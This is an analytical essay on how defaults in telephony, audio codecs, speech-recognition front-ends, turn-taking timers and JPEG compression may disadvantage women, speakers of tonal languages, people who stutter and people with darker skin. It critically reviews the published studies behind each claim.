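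By 1937 the band was close to today's. Affel (1937), in *Transmitted Frequency Range for Circuits in Broad-Band Systems*, described new systems that spaced calls 4,000 hertz apart and carried about 200 to 3,300 hertz over five links in a row. Keeping the 1930 band would have fitted a third more calls into the same frequencies. But on the proposed coaxial cable, the wider band added only about one to five percent to the cost of a circuit, because most of the cost was in the lines and terminal equipment.

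Hearing Health Matters' *Back to Basics* instead credits the 3,400-hertz limit to research by Miller and Licklider. Their work may have confirmed that the limit was good enough, but Bell was designing circuits close to it before then.

### Did the engineers know about women's voices?

Three years before Martin's article, Bell had evidence that removing high frequencies harmed women's speech more than men's. John Steinberg reported it in "Understanding Women" (Bell Laboratories Record, 1927). Twenty men and twenty women each read out a hundred simple English words. The women spoke as loudly as the men, but listeners recognised their consonants about ten percent less well. The sounds "s" and "z" were the hardest to recognise when women said them and among the easiest when men did.

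Removing frequencies above 5,000 hertz barely affected men's speech but made women's considerably harder to understand. Steinberg estimated that a circuit would have to carry frequencies up to 7,000 hertz for women to be as intelligible as men were at 5,000. He also noted that a typical woman's fundamental frequency was 250 hertz and a typical man's was 125, so a woman's voice has about half as many harmonics in any given range. The modern telephone band carries 12 harmonics of the woman's voice and 25 of the man's.

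Steinberg attributed part of the difficulty to the listener's ear, where the louder parts of speech can drown out high frequencies. He concluded that nature had designed women's speech to work best when soft, not that the equipment needed changing.

The composer Tina Tallon argued more broadly in *The New Yorker* in 2019 that engineers optimised everything from microphones to modes of transmission for lower voices, and that this shaped the old complaint that women who speak in public sound "shrill" (as summarised in ArtsJournal, *How Radio Technology Conspired Against Women's Voices*, 2019).

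The Bell papers support part of this argument. The company's researchers knew that women's speech lost more than men's in a narrow band, and the company chose one anyway. But Martin and Affel give intelligibility, noise and cost as the reasons, and neither mentions a preference for low voices. Martin does not state whether the speakers in the articulation tests were men or women. All-male tests would not have been unusual in speech research. The MIT Press Reader's *Bitching Betty Speaks* cites a count in which 40.5 percent of phonetic studies used only male speakers and fewer than 5 percent focused on women. That makes it plausible that Bell tested mostly men, but it isn't evidence about these tests. The band's lower limit also fits the argument badly, because it removes a typical man's fundamental frequency more thoroughly than a typical woman's.

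The telephone band meets the first two of the three conditions for a value choice. Bell could build wider circuits, since its new cables for radio programmes carried 50 to 8,000 hertz, and Steinberg's results imply that women would have gained more from them than men. The band meets the third condition only if the rule used to select it gave men more weight, which depends on who spoke in the tests.

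### Whose ears shaped the MP3

A telephone line always discards the same frequencies, whereas a *perceptual codec* such as MP3 uses a model of human hearing to determine what to discard from moment to moment. It relies on *masking*, in which a loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close together in frequency or time. The encoder divides the recording into short stretches and narrow frequency bands. For each one, it estimates how large an error could be before a listener would notice, and stores the sound just precisely enough to keep the error below that level. It can drop sounds that are already below that level.

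Jonathan Sterne's *MP3*, a 2012 history of the format, traces its approach to compression back to telephone companies' research on how little of a signal a listener needs. According to Zuberi's review of the book, Sterne also describes the listening tests of 1990 and 1991 that shaped the standard. The organisers tried to exclude personal taste, but they had to choose music to play, and their choices reflected the taste of audio engineers. One of the main test pieces was Suzanne Vega's "Tom's Diner".

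The listeners were experts who, in the words of Sterne (2012), "came to represent, in code, an anticipated future listening public". Using experts makes sense because they notice faults that most people miss, but their judgements also depend on how they were taught to listen. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of audio quality ratings, found that training can change the scores substantially, especially the way organisers introduce "anchors", the deliberately degraded recordings that they mix in for comparison.

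None of this shows that MP3 sounds worse to some groups of listeners or reproduces some voices less well. Showing either would require testing the same codec with different listeners and speakers.

### Two million recordings, twelve codec settings

In *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio Codecs*, Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025) tested six speech codecs for language and gender bias. Three came from the public telephone network, one was the internet-call codec Opus, and two were the neural codecs EnCodec and Descript. The older telephone codecs are still in wide use. Infobip, where the researchers work, handled about 4.3 billion calls with the two versions of the telephone codec G.711 in the second half of 2024.

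The language comparison used about 172,000 recordings in 17 languages, each processed with twelve codec settings, for a total of 2,061,600 files. The gender comparison used a separate collection, TIMIT, with 630 American speakers of English and 75,600 processed files, so the multilingual files provide no evidence about gender.

They scored every file with ViSQOL, a program that estimates how listeners would rate a recording on a scale from 1 to 5. It turns the original and the processed version into spectrograms (pictures of how much energy each frequency has over time), aligns them in pieces of about half a second, measures their similarity and converts that into a predicted rating. To compare two groups, the researchers used Cohen's d:

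d = (mean score of group 1 − mean score of group 2) / standard deviation within the groups.

The table gives the size of the gap between men and women, and between Romance languages (French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish) and Germanic ones (Dutch, English and German). Men scored higher than women with every codec.

| Codec | Kilobits per second | Gender gap (d) | Language gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
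| G.711 µ-law (telephone) | 64 | 1.24 | 0.13 |
| G.711 A-law (telephone) | 64 | 1.18 | 0.13 |
| G.729A (telephone) | 8 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Opus (internet calls) | 6 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Opus | 8 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Opus | 12 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Opus | 24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| EnCodec (neural) | 3 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| EnCodec | 6 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| EnCodec | 12 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| EnCodec | 24 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Descript (neural) | 8 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

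If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 1.24 means that a randomly chosen recording of a man scores higher than one of a woman about 81 percent of the time. For the largest language gap, a d of 0.35, the figure is 60 percent. Gender accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores with G.711 µ-law, while language group accounted for less than 3 percent with EnCodec. The telephone codecs' gender bias is therefore strong, while EnCodec's language bias is real but small. Descript's results need more caution because the researchers could not reproduce its advertised bitrate, and some files were eight times as large as they should have been. Age, race, education and American dialect region made little or no difference with any codec.

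Altwlkany and colleagues suggest that the rules of the telephone codecs fit the male voice better. But the narrow band alone may explain the gap. G.711 uses eight times as many bits as G.729A, yet its gap is slightly larger, and with Opus the gap shrinks as the bitrate rises from levels meant for narrowband speech to levels meant for wideband. Steinberg's results would also predict this. The experiment did not separate the two explanations, but scoring recordings filtered to the telephone band without compressing them would.

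They attribute the language gap to training data with too few languages, but their own figures don't fit this explanation well. With EnCodec at 12 kilobits per second, English scored 3.28, below French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Greek, Russian and Turkish, although the training data surely represents English better than most languages. Of the ten languages reported separately, only Dutch scored lower, at 3.14. Spanish also scored higher than Dutch with Opus, which is not a neural codec. Volunteers made the recordings, so differences in microphones and background noise between languages could account for some of the gap.

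### Who tuned the quality score?

ViSQOL itself has a reference population, the human listeners whose ratings its developers used to fit its predictions. Chinen, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *ViSQOL v3*, describe the known rating datasets as fairly small and homogeneous, but do not report who the listeners were. They also warn that measures of this kind tend to work badly on codecs that generate new sound instead of reproducing the original wave, which is a reason to trust ViSQOL's scores less for neural codecs than for G.711.

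The score also influences which codecs get built. *SoundStream* (2021), which introduced an early neural codec, used ViSQOL to choose between versions of its model. The paper found that ViSQOL agreed well with human ratings, but all the raters were native English speakers. A codec could therefore do well throughout development without anyone checking how it sounds to a Yoruba speaker.

This is a smaller worry for the gender gap, because ViSQOL compares each voice with its own original. A lower score for women therefore means that the codec changed their spectrograms more than men's. It is less certain how much worse a listener would find the result.

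### Neural codecs as tokenizers for speech

Many language models that handle speech now use a neural codec as their tokenizer. The codec's encoder turns each short frame of sound into a list of numbers, then looks up the closest match in a *codebook*, a learned list of typical patterns. A second codebook encodes what the first match missed, a third encodes what is still missing, and so on. The positions of the chosen entries are the tokens. The bitrate follows from

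bits per second = frames per second × number of codebooks × log₂(entries per codebook).

EnCodec uses 75 frames per second and up to 32 codebooks of 1,024 entries each. Each token takes 10 bits, so using all 32 codebooks produces 75 × 32 = 2,400 tokens, or 24,000 bits, per second. Using only the first four cuts this to 300 tokens per second. Because the frame rate is fixed, a second of speech takes the same number of tokens in every language, so any inequality between languages would be in the information the tokens lose.

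Speech models often generate the first codebook, or the first few, separately from the rest. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested what information 17 codecs preserve at each codebook level. They rebuilt recordings from the first k of K codebooks and used classifiers to predict traits such as the speaker's sex, accent and age. For each trait, they found the smallest k at which agreement with the predictions on the original recordings was at least 90 percent of the agreement reached with all K codebooks.

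Sex needed the fewest codebooks, accent needed more, and age group and voice quality (such as huskiness or nasality) needed the most. A model that uses only a few codebooks may therefore receive a voice that is recognisably female but has lost signs of the speaker's age. Fluent speech and the various kinds of stuttering needed similar numbers, which is mildly reassuring for people who stutter. But the 90 percent threshold is relative to each codec's own best result, so the study does not show how much of a trait is lost even when every codebook is used, or whether some speakers' words are degraded more than others'.

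### From quality scores to recognition errors

In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, Okocha and Grant (2026) passed conversations in African-accented English through neural codecs and transcribed the results with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The word error rate was 17.3 percent on the uncompressed recordings. After compression, it ranged from 28 percent with the best setting of the codec DAC to 76 percent with the most extreme setting of SemantiCodec.

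The smaller increases are uncertain. For DAC at 8 kilobits per second, the main comparison gives an error rate of 29.7 percent, but a later experiment with the same dataset and recogniser gives 21.2 percent, and the paper does not explain the difference. In that later experiment, training about 1 percent of the codec's parameters on just 35 hours of African-accented speech lowered the rate to 17.8 percent, almost back to the uncompressed level. At least some of the added errors therefore came from how the codec had been tuned. The study had no comparison group of non-African speakers, so it does not establish that compression affects their speech less.

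Across 30 codec settings, those with lower ViSQOL scores tended to cause more word errors (the correlation between scores and error rates was −0.74). Two other popular quality measures, NISQA and UTMOS, predicted errors much less reliably, and NISQA's top-ranked setting was among the worst for recognition. ViSQOL's absolute values were hardly informative either, because its average for these conversations was 4.87 out of 5 while error rates rose by more than half.

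A correlation across codecs may not hold across speakers. Altwlkany and colleagues ran no speech recogniser, so we can't convert their gender gap of 1.24 into a number of extra mistakes for women. A recogniser trained on many telephone calls might cope with the missing frequencies better than one trained on studio recordings. To measure the effect, researchers could transcribe the TIMIT recordings before and after G.711 and compare how much the word error rate rises for women and for men. Comparing the increases would separate the codec's effect from any bias the recogniser already had.

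## Mel filterbanks and silence cut-offs in speech recognition

After a codec has restored the sound wave, most speech recognisers reduce it again, to a few dozen numbers for each moment of sound, one for each band of frequencies. The bands are usually spaced by the mel scale. A 2026 paper attributes higher error rates in languages such as Vietnamese, where pitch distinguishes one word from another, to that scale. Live systems also have a default length of silence that they take as the end of a turn, and this too can put some speakers at a disadvantage.

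### From sound wave to mel features

Toussaint, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the Role of Pre-Processing Parameters in Audio-based Embedded Machine Learning*, describe the usual steps:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping frames. A common choice is 25 milliseconds, with a new frame every 10.
2. Fade each frame out at its edges, so that the cut itself adds fewer false frequencies.
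3. Apply a Fourier transform, which gives the power at each frequency.
4. Add up the power inside each of a set of overlapping triangular filters, spaced evenly on the mel scale.
5. Take the logarithm of each total, which compresses the range between loud and soft.

The result is a log mel spectrogram. Some systems then apply another transform and keep only the first dozen or so numbers, called MFCCs, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum but not its fine detail.

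The usual formula for converting a frequency f in hertz to mels is

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700).

The mel formula gives 1,000 mels at 1,000 hertz and 2,840 mels at 8,000 hertz. Forty filters divide the range from 0 to 2,840 mels into 41 steps of 69.3 mels each. These steps widen in hertz as frequency rises. The fourth and fifth filters are centred at 195 and 252 hertz, 57 hertz apart, while the centres of the last two are almost 490 hertz apart. Each filter is a triangle that reaches from the centre of the filter below to the centre of the filter above, so the one centred at 195 hertz collects power from 142 to 252 hertz.

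### The listeners behind the mel scale

Stevens, Volkmann and Newman published the first mel scale in 1937. Five listeners adjusted one tone until it sounded half as high as another, at ten different frequencies. One listener, a trained musician, reported being unable to ignore octaves and other musical intervals, according to Warren's (2009) post to a mailing list for hearing researchers.

Stevens and Volkmann replaced this scale in 1940. Their listeners divided each of three overlapping frequency ranges, which together ran from 40 to 12,000 hertz, into four steps that sounded equal. Speech engineers adopted the 1940 scale, and the formula above is a later approximation of it.

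Donald Greenwood, who worked in Stevens's laboratory as a student, thinks they should not have. The 1940 experiment did not control for whether listeners heard the tones in rising or falling order. In 1956 Stevens had Greenwood and another student run a check with the original equipment. Seven listeners placed three tones between 400 and 7,000 hertz so that the steps sounded equal, and all seven set the tones higher when they listened in rising order. Greenwood (2009) found that the rising-order settings matched the mel scale and the falling-order settings did not, which suggests that the 1940 scale is biased.

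When Greenwood combined the two orders, equal steps in pitch corresponded to equal distances along the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that sorts sound by frequency. If engineers spaced 40 filters by his map of the cochlea, the centres near 200 hertz would be about 35 hertz apart, instead of 57 on the mel scale. The filters would be closer together than mel filters below roughly 800 hertz and further apart above that. So the alleged bias does reduce detail somewhat at the frequencies where voices have their pitch.

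Other experiments contradict the mel scale. In a 1965 replication of the half-pitch experiment that Warren describes, for tones in the middle of the range, listeners set the second tone close to half the frequency of the first, an octave lower. Elmasian and Birnbaum (1984) derived a pitch scale that closely approximates the musical scale. The hearing researcher Jont Allen, however, maintained in the same mailing-list discussion that the mel scale and the map of the cochlea agree within experimental error.

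The mel scale can also be defended without relying on listeners. *On the relationship between speech and hearing* (2024) reports a frequency scale computed only from recordings of speech, to bring out what different speakers have in common when they say the same thing. This scale was approximately equal to the mel scale, and it aligned the resonances of a vowel well across speakers. That is a good reason to use the mel scale for recognising vowels, but not necessarily tones. To recognise tones, a system has to track the speaker's pitch, which it can mostly ignore when identifying a vowel.

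The critics object to the order of the tones, the method and the small number of listeners. They give no reason to think that five Vietnamese listeners would have produced a different scale.

### Seven front-ends and eleven languages

Chauhan and Pundhir (2026) argue in *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations* that the mel scale disadvantages speakers of tonal languages. They trained the same small network (5 million parameters) on the output of seven front-ends. The test recordings came from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. There were 2,000 recordings for each of five tonal languages (Mandarin, Cantonese, Vietnamese, Thai and Punjabi) and six non-tonal ones (English, Spanish, German, French, Italian and Dutch).

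With the mel front-end, the error rate was 31.2 percent for the tonal languages and 18.7 percent for the others. With LEAF, a front-end that learns its own filters during training, the rates were 25.8 and 17.5 percent. The gap fell by about a third, from 12.5 points to 8.3.

The proposed explanation is that mel filterbanks capture too little detail at low frequencies. Chauhan and Pundhir assume that telling tones apart requires detecting a pitch change of about 1 percent, or 2 hertz at 200 hertz. Mel filters around that frequency are spaced 29 times as far apart as that. Two other results fit this explanation. LEAF placed 42 percent of its filters between 80 and 500 hertz for tonal languages, compared with 23 percent for mel. In a matching test on individual features of speech, LEAF raised accuracy on tones from 71.2 to 83.7 percent, but accuracy on vowels by only 1.9 points.

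These results are a good reason to investigate front-ends, but they contradict the paper's claim that such disparities originate in signal processing and not in biased training data. Two thirds of the gap remained with the best front-end.

The 12.5-point gap is also hard to interpret because it compares two different measures. Chauhan and Pundhir scored the tonal languages by wrong characters and the others by wrong words, although both figures appear in the headline as word error rates. Word error rates are normally higher, because one wrong character makes a whole word wrong. Scoring every language by words would probably widen the gap, so the mismatch doesn't explain it.

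The per-language error rates don't average to the headline figures either. With mel filterbanks, they average 32.2 percent for the tonal languages and 19.0 percent for the others. With LEAF, the averages are 25.3 and 17.8 percent, so the gap would fall by 44 percent instead of 34. Weighting the languages differently can't explain the mismatch, because LEAF lowered the error rate by at least 5.6 points in every tonal language, while the headline drop for these languages is only 5.4 points.

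A more serious problem is that only the test sets were equal in size. The paper gives no figures for the amount of training speech, and Common Voice has far more of it for English than for Vietnamese or Punjabi. English had the lowest error rate of the eleven languages and Vietnamese had the highest, as one would expect from the amount of data alone.

### Does filter spacing explain the errors?

If coarse filters caused the errors, front-ends with finer spacing at low frequencies should have had lower error rates. The table compares the error rates with the approximate distance between filter centres near 200 hertz, calculated from the number of filters and assuming they cover frequencies up to 8,000 hertz.

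| Front-end | Spacing near 200 Hz | Tonal errors | Non-tonal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQT (12 bands per octave, like piano keys) | 12 Hz | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| ERB (based on the widths of the ear's filters) | 47 Hz | 26.4% | 17.8% |
| Mel | 57 Hz | 31.2% | 18.7% |
| Mel with automatic volume control (PCEN) | 57 Hz | 28.9% | 18.2% |
| Bark (an older scale of hearing) | 85 to 100 Hz | 27.2% | 18.1% |
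| SincNet | learned | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| LEAF | learned | 25.8% | 17.5% |

The results do not show the expected pattern. CQT has by far the finest spacing, but it did worse on tonal languages than Bark, which has the coarsest. ERB removed almost as much of the gap as LEAF, although its filter spacing is still more than 20 times the 2 hertz claimed to be necessary. Above about 380 hertz, its filters are even further apart than mel filters. PCEN keeps the mel filters and changes only how the front-end scales loudness, yet it achieved over 40 percent of LEAF's improvement on tonal languages. SincNet can adjust the position of its filters, but it gained almost nothing.

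The front-end clearly made a difference in this network, especially for tonal languages. LEAF reduced errors by 17 percent for tonal languages and 6 percent for the others. But the seven front-ends differ in the number of filters, their shape and the treatment of loudness as well as in spacing, and something other than spacing seems to account for much of the difference. A cleaner experiment would vary only the spacing, use equal hours of training speech for each language, and repeat the training several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

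The theory behind the claim is also flawed because it treats all frequencies within one filter's width as indistinguishable. Locating one tone is a different problem from separating two. A 25-millisecond frame cannot separate tones closer together than about 1/0.025 = 40 hertz, whatever scale the filters follow, but it can locate a single tone much more precisely. In an example from the course notes *HG4052 · Speech Synthesis & Recognition*, a curve through the three strongest values correctly locates a tone at 700 hertz, although the values are 31.25 hertz apart.

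Mel filters overlap, so together they can register a change in frequency smaller than the spacing between their centres. For example, ignoring the blur from the short frame, 91 percent of the power of a pure tone at 200 hertz goes to the filter centred at 195 hertz and 9 percent to the one at 252. If the tone rises to 210 hertz, the split becomes 74 to 26. The second filter's output triples, which a network can easily detect.

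Like a mel filterbank, the human ear filters sound into frequency bands, which are about 46 hertz wide near 200 hertz by the standard ERB formula. By Chauhan and Pundhir's criterion, these bands would be about 23 times too wide for tonal languages such as Vietnamese, yet people understand them well.

A voice also gives more evidence of its pitch than a single frequency would, because its higher harmonics move further than the pitch itself. If the pitch rises from 200 to 210 hertz, the fifth harmonic moves from 1,000 to 1,050, about half the distance between mel filters there. Many lexical tones also rise or fall instead of staying at one pitch. A syllable lasting a fifth of a second covers about 20 frames, so the network can follow the change from frame to frame.

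Mel filters still do not preserve pitch perfectly. For a deep voice at 100 hertz, the harmonics are only 100 hertz apart, so the filters start to blend them quite low in the spectrum. A small network trained on little speech may also fail to learn a faint cue.

The paper's case is stronger for music. Replacing mel with CQT raised accuracy on quarter-tones, which are common in Arabic music, from 67.4 to 84.2 percent, while accuracy on semitones rose by less than a point. We would expect this selective improvement if the front-end were the cause. It also illustrates the difference between spacing and precision, because accuracy on quarter-tones improved even though they fall between CQT's bands, which are a semitone apart.

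### What recognisers lose when pitch is flat

Liang and Levow (2025), in *Tone in Perspective*, measured how much recognisers depend on pitch. They trained one recogniser for each of six languages on two hours of Common Voice recordings, then replaced the changing pitch of each test recording with its average, leaving the timing, loudness and broad shape of the spectrum unchanged.

| Language | Word error rate, original | Word error rate, flat pitch | Increase in points |
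|---|---|---|---|
| Thai (tonal) | 28.8% | 52.0% | 23.2 |
| Mandarin (tonal) | 47.8% | 67.2% | 19.4 |
| Vietnamese (tonal) | 71.5% | 83.3% | 11.8 |
| Uzbek | 78.2% | 85.7% | 7.5 |
| Turkish | 74.3% | 81.6% | 7.3 |
| Indonesian | 59.9% | 66.8% | 6.9 |

Flat pitch did more harm in the tonal languages, as expected. Before testing, Liang and Levow had converted the tonal languages to spellings with a number for each tone, so a word with the wrong tone counted as wrong. When they ignored the numbers, flattening raised the error rate by only 6.3 points in Thai and 5.0 in Vietnamese, slightly less than in the non-tonal languages. The extra damage was therefore in the tones themselves. (The equivalent figures for Mandarin cannot be right, because they show more errors when tone is ignored than when it counts.)

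The experiment shows that pitch matters for recognising tonal languages. It does not show that mel filters lose pitch information, because the model, XLS-R, takes the raw sound wave as input and has no mel filters. On the original recordings, all three tonal languages had lower word error rates than Uzbek and Turkish. The different spelling systems make this comparison rough, but tonal languages evidently need not have much higher error rates than non-tonal ones.

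Even with flat pitch, the model got about 61 percent of Thai tones right, compared with the 36 percent it would have scored by always guessing "mid", the most common tone. Other cues must have helped, such as syllable length or the surrounding words. Liang and Levow suggest that Vietnamese suffered less than Thai and Mandarin because some of its tones also involve a creaky or breathy voice. They add that flattened speech sounds unlike anything in the training data, so some of the errors may come from that mismatch rather than from missing tones.

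Metze, Sheikh and colleagues did the reverse in *Models of Tone for Tonal and Non-Tonal Languages*, adding 15 measurements of pitch and its movement to each frame of input to an older type of recogniser. If the ordinary features lacked information that tonal languages badly need, these measurements should have helped those languages much more than others.

| Language | Errors without pitch features | Errors with pitch features | Relative reduction |
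|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese (tonal) | 54.7% | 51.7% | 5.5% |
| Tagalog | 54.6% | 52.8% | 3.3% |
| English | 16.0% | 15.5% | 3.1% |
| Cantonese (tonal, scored by character) | 51.4% | 50.7% | 1.4% |

Vietnamese gained the most, but Cantonese gained less than English. The paper's summary gives 4.0 percent for Cantonese because it starts from a weaker baseline. The effects are small and do not correspond to whether a language is tonal.

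Discarding pitch is a better candidate for a hidden value choice than the mel scale. Metze and colleagues also write that most recognisers discarded pitch as irrelevant because engineers had mostly worked on non-tonal languages. They quote the developers of a 1997 Mandarin system, who adapted their English system and changed its structure "only when absolutely necessary". A workable alternative existed, but this rule made the English design the default. The disadvantage to speakers of tonal languages was probably modest in most cases, judging by the table.

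Large recognisers provide further evidence that mel features can represent tone. OpenAI's Whisper takes mel features from 25-millisecond frames. PhoWhisper, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen's 2024 adaptation of Whisper to Vietnamese, got about 8 percent of words wrong on Common Voice, while Chauhan and Pundhir's network got 35 percent of characters wrong with mel. Thonburian Whisper, a Thai adaptation from the same year, got about 7 percent of words wrong. FireRedASR, a 2025 Mandarin system that also uses mel filters, averaged about 3 percent of characters wrong on four public tests.

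By the data processing inequality, training could not have recovered tones that the front-end had erased. These models could still be guessing some tones from context. Testing them on isolated syllables, which provide no such context, would show how much tone information the features carry. But the mel scale is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a Vietnamese speaker using a large recogniser.

### Settings in small devices

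Phones, earbuds and smart speakers often run a tiny recogniser that detects only a few words. Engineers working on these recognisers have less room to compensate for a poor front-end by using a bigger network. Toussaint and colleagues found that five of seven earlier studies of such systems used 25-millisecond frames, and that most studies had borrowed standard settings without testing others.

The researchers tested many combinations of settings on 35 short words such as "yes" and "stop", using two small networks, and compared the results for men and women. Women made up about 30 percent of the speakers, so the researchers weighted the sexes equally in training. They measured accuracy with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect recognition and 0 for guessing.

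In the larger of the two networks, fewer mel filters generally gave higher accuracy and a smaller gap between the sexes. This is another reason to doubt that finer frequency detail automatically makes a front-end fairer.

The most accurate version of that network scored 0.877, and its fairness score implies a difference of about 0.01 between men and women. The fairest version scored 0.849 with practically no difference. Choosing the fairest version would therefore make recognition worse for both sexes.

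For the smaller network, Toussaint and colleagues report that tuning the settings can improve fairness by 81 percent while lowering accuracy by 4.2 points. The percentage is correct but misleading, because the gap fell only from about 0.0005 to 0.0001. Many users would notice the lost accuracy, but none would notice such a small change in the gap. When researchers try so many combinations of settings, some will also give almost perfectly equal results by chance.

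Favouring speed had a more worrying effect. For the smaller network, the settings that favoured quick processing were less accurate and had a gap between men and women of about 0.018, more than 30 times as large as the gap with the most accurate settings. A developer who optimised only for speed would not see the gap without testing men and women separately.

The largest loss came from a mismatch between devices. When the smaller network had learned from recordings with 16,000 measurements per second and then received recordings with 8,000, or the reverse, the best score with MFCCs fell from 0.804 to 0.25. Log mel spectrograms were less accurate under normal conditions but were much less affected by the mismatch. A developer who tests only on good microphones would choose MFCCs, and people with cheaper hardware would get a device that barely works.

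### How long a pause ends a turn

A voice assistant has to detect when the user has finished speaking. The simplest method is a timer. A detector labels each moment as speech or silence, and once silence has lasted longer than a fixed cut-off, the system stops listening and starts to answer. In OpenAI's interface for live speech, the default cut-off is 500 milliseconds.

A short cut-off makes the assistant feel responsive, but it interrupts people who pause in the middle of a sentence. Many people who stutter have blocks, in which they are trying to say a sound and nothing comes out, and the timer cannot distinguish a block from the end of a request. If each pause has a probability p of exceeding the cut-off, and a sentence has n pauses, the chance of an interruption is

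1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In an invented example, a fluent speaker pauses twice per sentence, while a speaker who stutters pauses four times, and for longer.

| Cut-off | Fluent speaker: p per pause | Sentences interrupted | Speaker who stutters: p per pause | Sentences interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2% | 4% | 20% | 59% |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% | 11% |

The longer cut-off makes everyone wait an extra second for each answer. For the fluent speaker, avoiding an occasional interruption isn't worth that wait, but for the less fluent speaker, the longer cut-off determines whether the assistant is usable. A team that tuned the cut-off on fluent speakers would pick the shorter one and might never learn about the 59 percent.

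Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, surveyed 61 people who stutter. Respondents wanted to use speech recognition but reported that it often cut them off or misunderstood them. The researchers then collected voice commands and dictation from 91 people who stutter and made several changes to a consumer recogniser, including retuning its cut-off. The system then cut speakers off 79 percent less often, and its word error rate fell from 25.4 to 9.9 percent. The other changes dealt with repeated sounds and words, so the cut-off accounts for only part of the fall in error rate.

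This default meets the conditions for a value choice more clearly than the mel scale does. A longer cut-off is trivial to implement, and it inconveniences people who would rather not wait instead of people who pause. Whether the third condition holds depends on whose speech a company used for tuning. The cut-off also doesn't have to be the same for everybody. Apple lets iPhone users make Siri wait longer, although this only helps those who find the setting. Some newer systems use the words to predict whether a sentence is finished, which should help with a block in mid-sentence but may be less reliable in languages or dialects with little training data.

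### Text that nobody spoke

Pauses can also cause errors in transcripts of recordings. Whisper processes audio in 30-second pieces and generates the transcript one token at a time, much as a language model does. When a piece contains little speech, Whisper may still produce fluent sentences that nobody said.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined Whisper's transcripts of recordings from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and from a comparison group. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38 percent were potentially harmful, for instance because they described violence or made up facts about someone. Invented text was more common for speakers whose recordings contained a larger share of silence, which is typical of aphasia.

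At a rate of one percent, a hospital would get about ten transcripts with invented text for every thousand recordings. The link with silence is a correlation, and silence may not be the cause, because people with aphasia also speak in ways that are rare in training data. Researchers could test the effect of silence separately by inserting silences into fluent recordings and counting the inventions.

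To filter out silence, Whisper's software by default skips a segment if the model's estimated probability of "no speech" is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1. Text that the model invents with high confidence therefore passes the filter. Developers can instead remove silent stretches before Whisper receives the recording, but the detector that does this has its own threshold. If they set it too aggressively, it will delete the speech of quiet or hesitant speakers, and their words may be missing from the transcript.

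## Image compression and skin tone

JPEG, long the standard format for digital photos, removes faint patterns from an image by rounding them to zero. Very strong compression makes face recognition less accurate for everyone, and the loss tends to be larger for people with darker skin. At ordinary quality settings, this difference is small or undetectable.

### How JPEG shrinks a photo

A digital colour picture starts with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. JPEG software normally processes them in five steps:

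1. Convert the three colours into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Brightness is Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. Green counts most because the eye is most sensitive to it. The colour channels, Cb and Cr, record how far blue and red differ from the brightness.
2. Lower the resolution of the two colour channels.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, and describe each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to finely rippled. The amount of each pattern is its *coefficient*.
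4. Divide each coefficient by a number from a *quantisation table*, and round the result to a whole number.
5. Pack these whole numbers, most of which are now zero, into as few bits as possible without further loss.

The second step is usually *4:2:0 chroma subsampling*. A square of 2 by 2 pixels starts with 12 numbers. JPEG keeps all four brightness values but only one Cb and one Cr for the whole square, so 6 numbers remain. Viewers rarely notice, because the eye is less sensitive to changes in colour than in brightness.

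Most of the remaining loss comes from the rounding. For a coefficient c and a table entry q, called the step,

stored value = round(c / q), and restored value = stored value × q.

With a step of 10, a coefficient of 23 comes back as 20, and a coefficient of 4 comes back as zero. The vision researchers Ahumada and Watson note that the standard leaves the choice of steps to the user, but most users just pick a quality setting. In a widely used free software library, quality 50 applies the example tables from the JPEG standard unchanged, quality 75 halves the steps, and quality 5 multiplies them by ten, up to a limit of 255.

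### Whose eyes set the tables

*JPEG-1 standard 25 years* (Hudson, Léger and colleagues, 2018), written by members of the original development team, describes where the tables came from. Laboratories in Germany, France and Denmark showed viewers each of the 64 patterns under standardised conditions to find the smallest amplitude the viewers could see. That amplitude became the step for that pattern. The description of these measurements does not give the number of viewers.

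The team judged the compressed pictures on television studio monitors at 720 by 576 pixels. They began with a small set of test pictures and later amended it. In January 1988, they made the final choice between three competing methods using five new photos that nobody had used for tuning. Testing on new photos was good practice, but five photos cannot cover many combinations of skin, lighting and background.

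ISO/IEC (1993) included the tables in the standard "as examples only" and warned that they may not suit a particular application, but many programs made them the default. Thresholds that the laboratories measured for people looking at television screens now also determine what a face recognition system receives. This is an example of the emergent bias described earlier.

Hudson and colleagues also tried varying the table with brightness, using larger steps for dark blocks because people see detail less well in dark areas. They dropped the idea because neighbouring blocks with different tables were visibly different and the files hardly got smaller. If they had kept it, dark skin would lose more detail in JPEG photos than it does now.

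### Could dark skin lose more texture?

Using the same steps everywhere could still affect dark skin more. Fine wrinkles and pores change the brightness of skin by some percentage, so the same texture produces a smaller change on dark skin. Suppose a pattern's coefficient is 10 percent of its block's average brightness (for a diagonal pattern, a ripple of about 2.5 percent in the pixels), and the step is 16, a value from the standard's example table for brightness.

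| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness of the block | 160 | 60 |
| Coefficient of the texture | 16 | 6 |
| Coefficient divided by 16 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Stored value | 1 | 0 |
| Restored coefficient | 16 | 0 |

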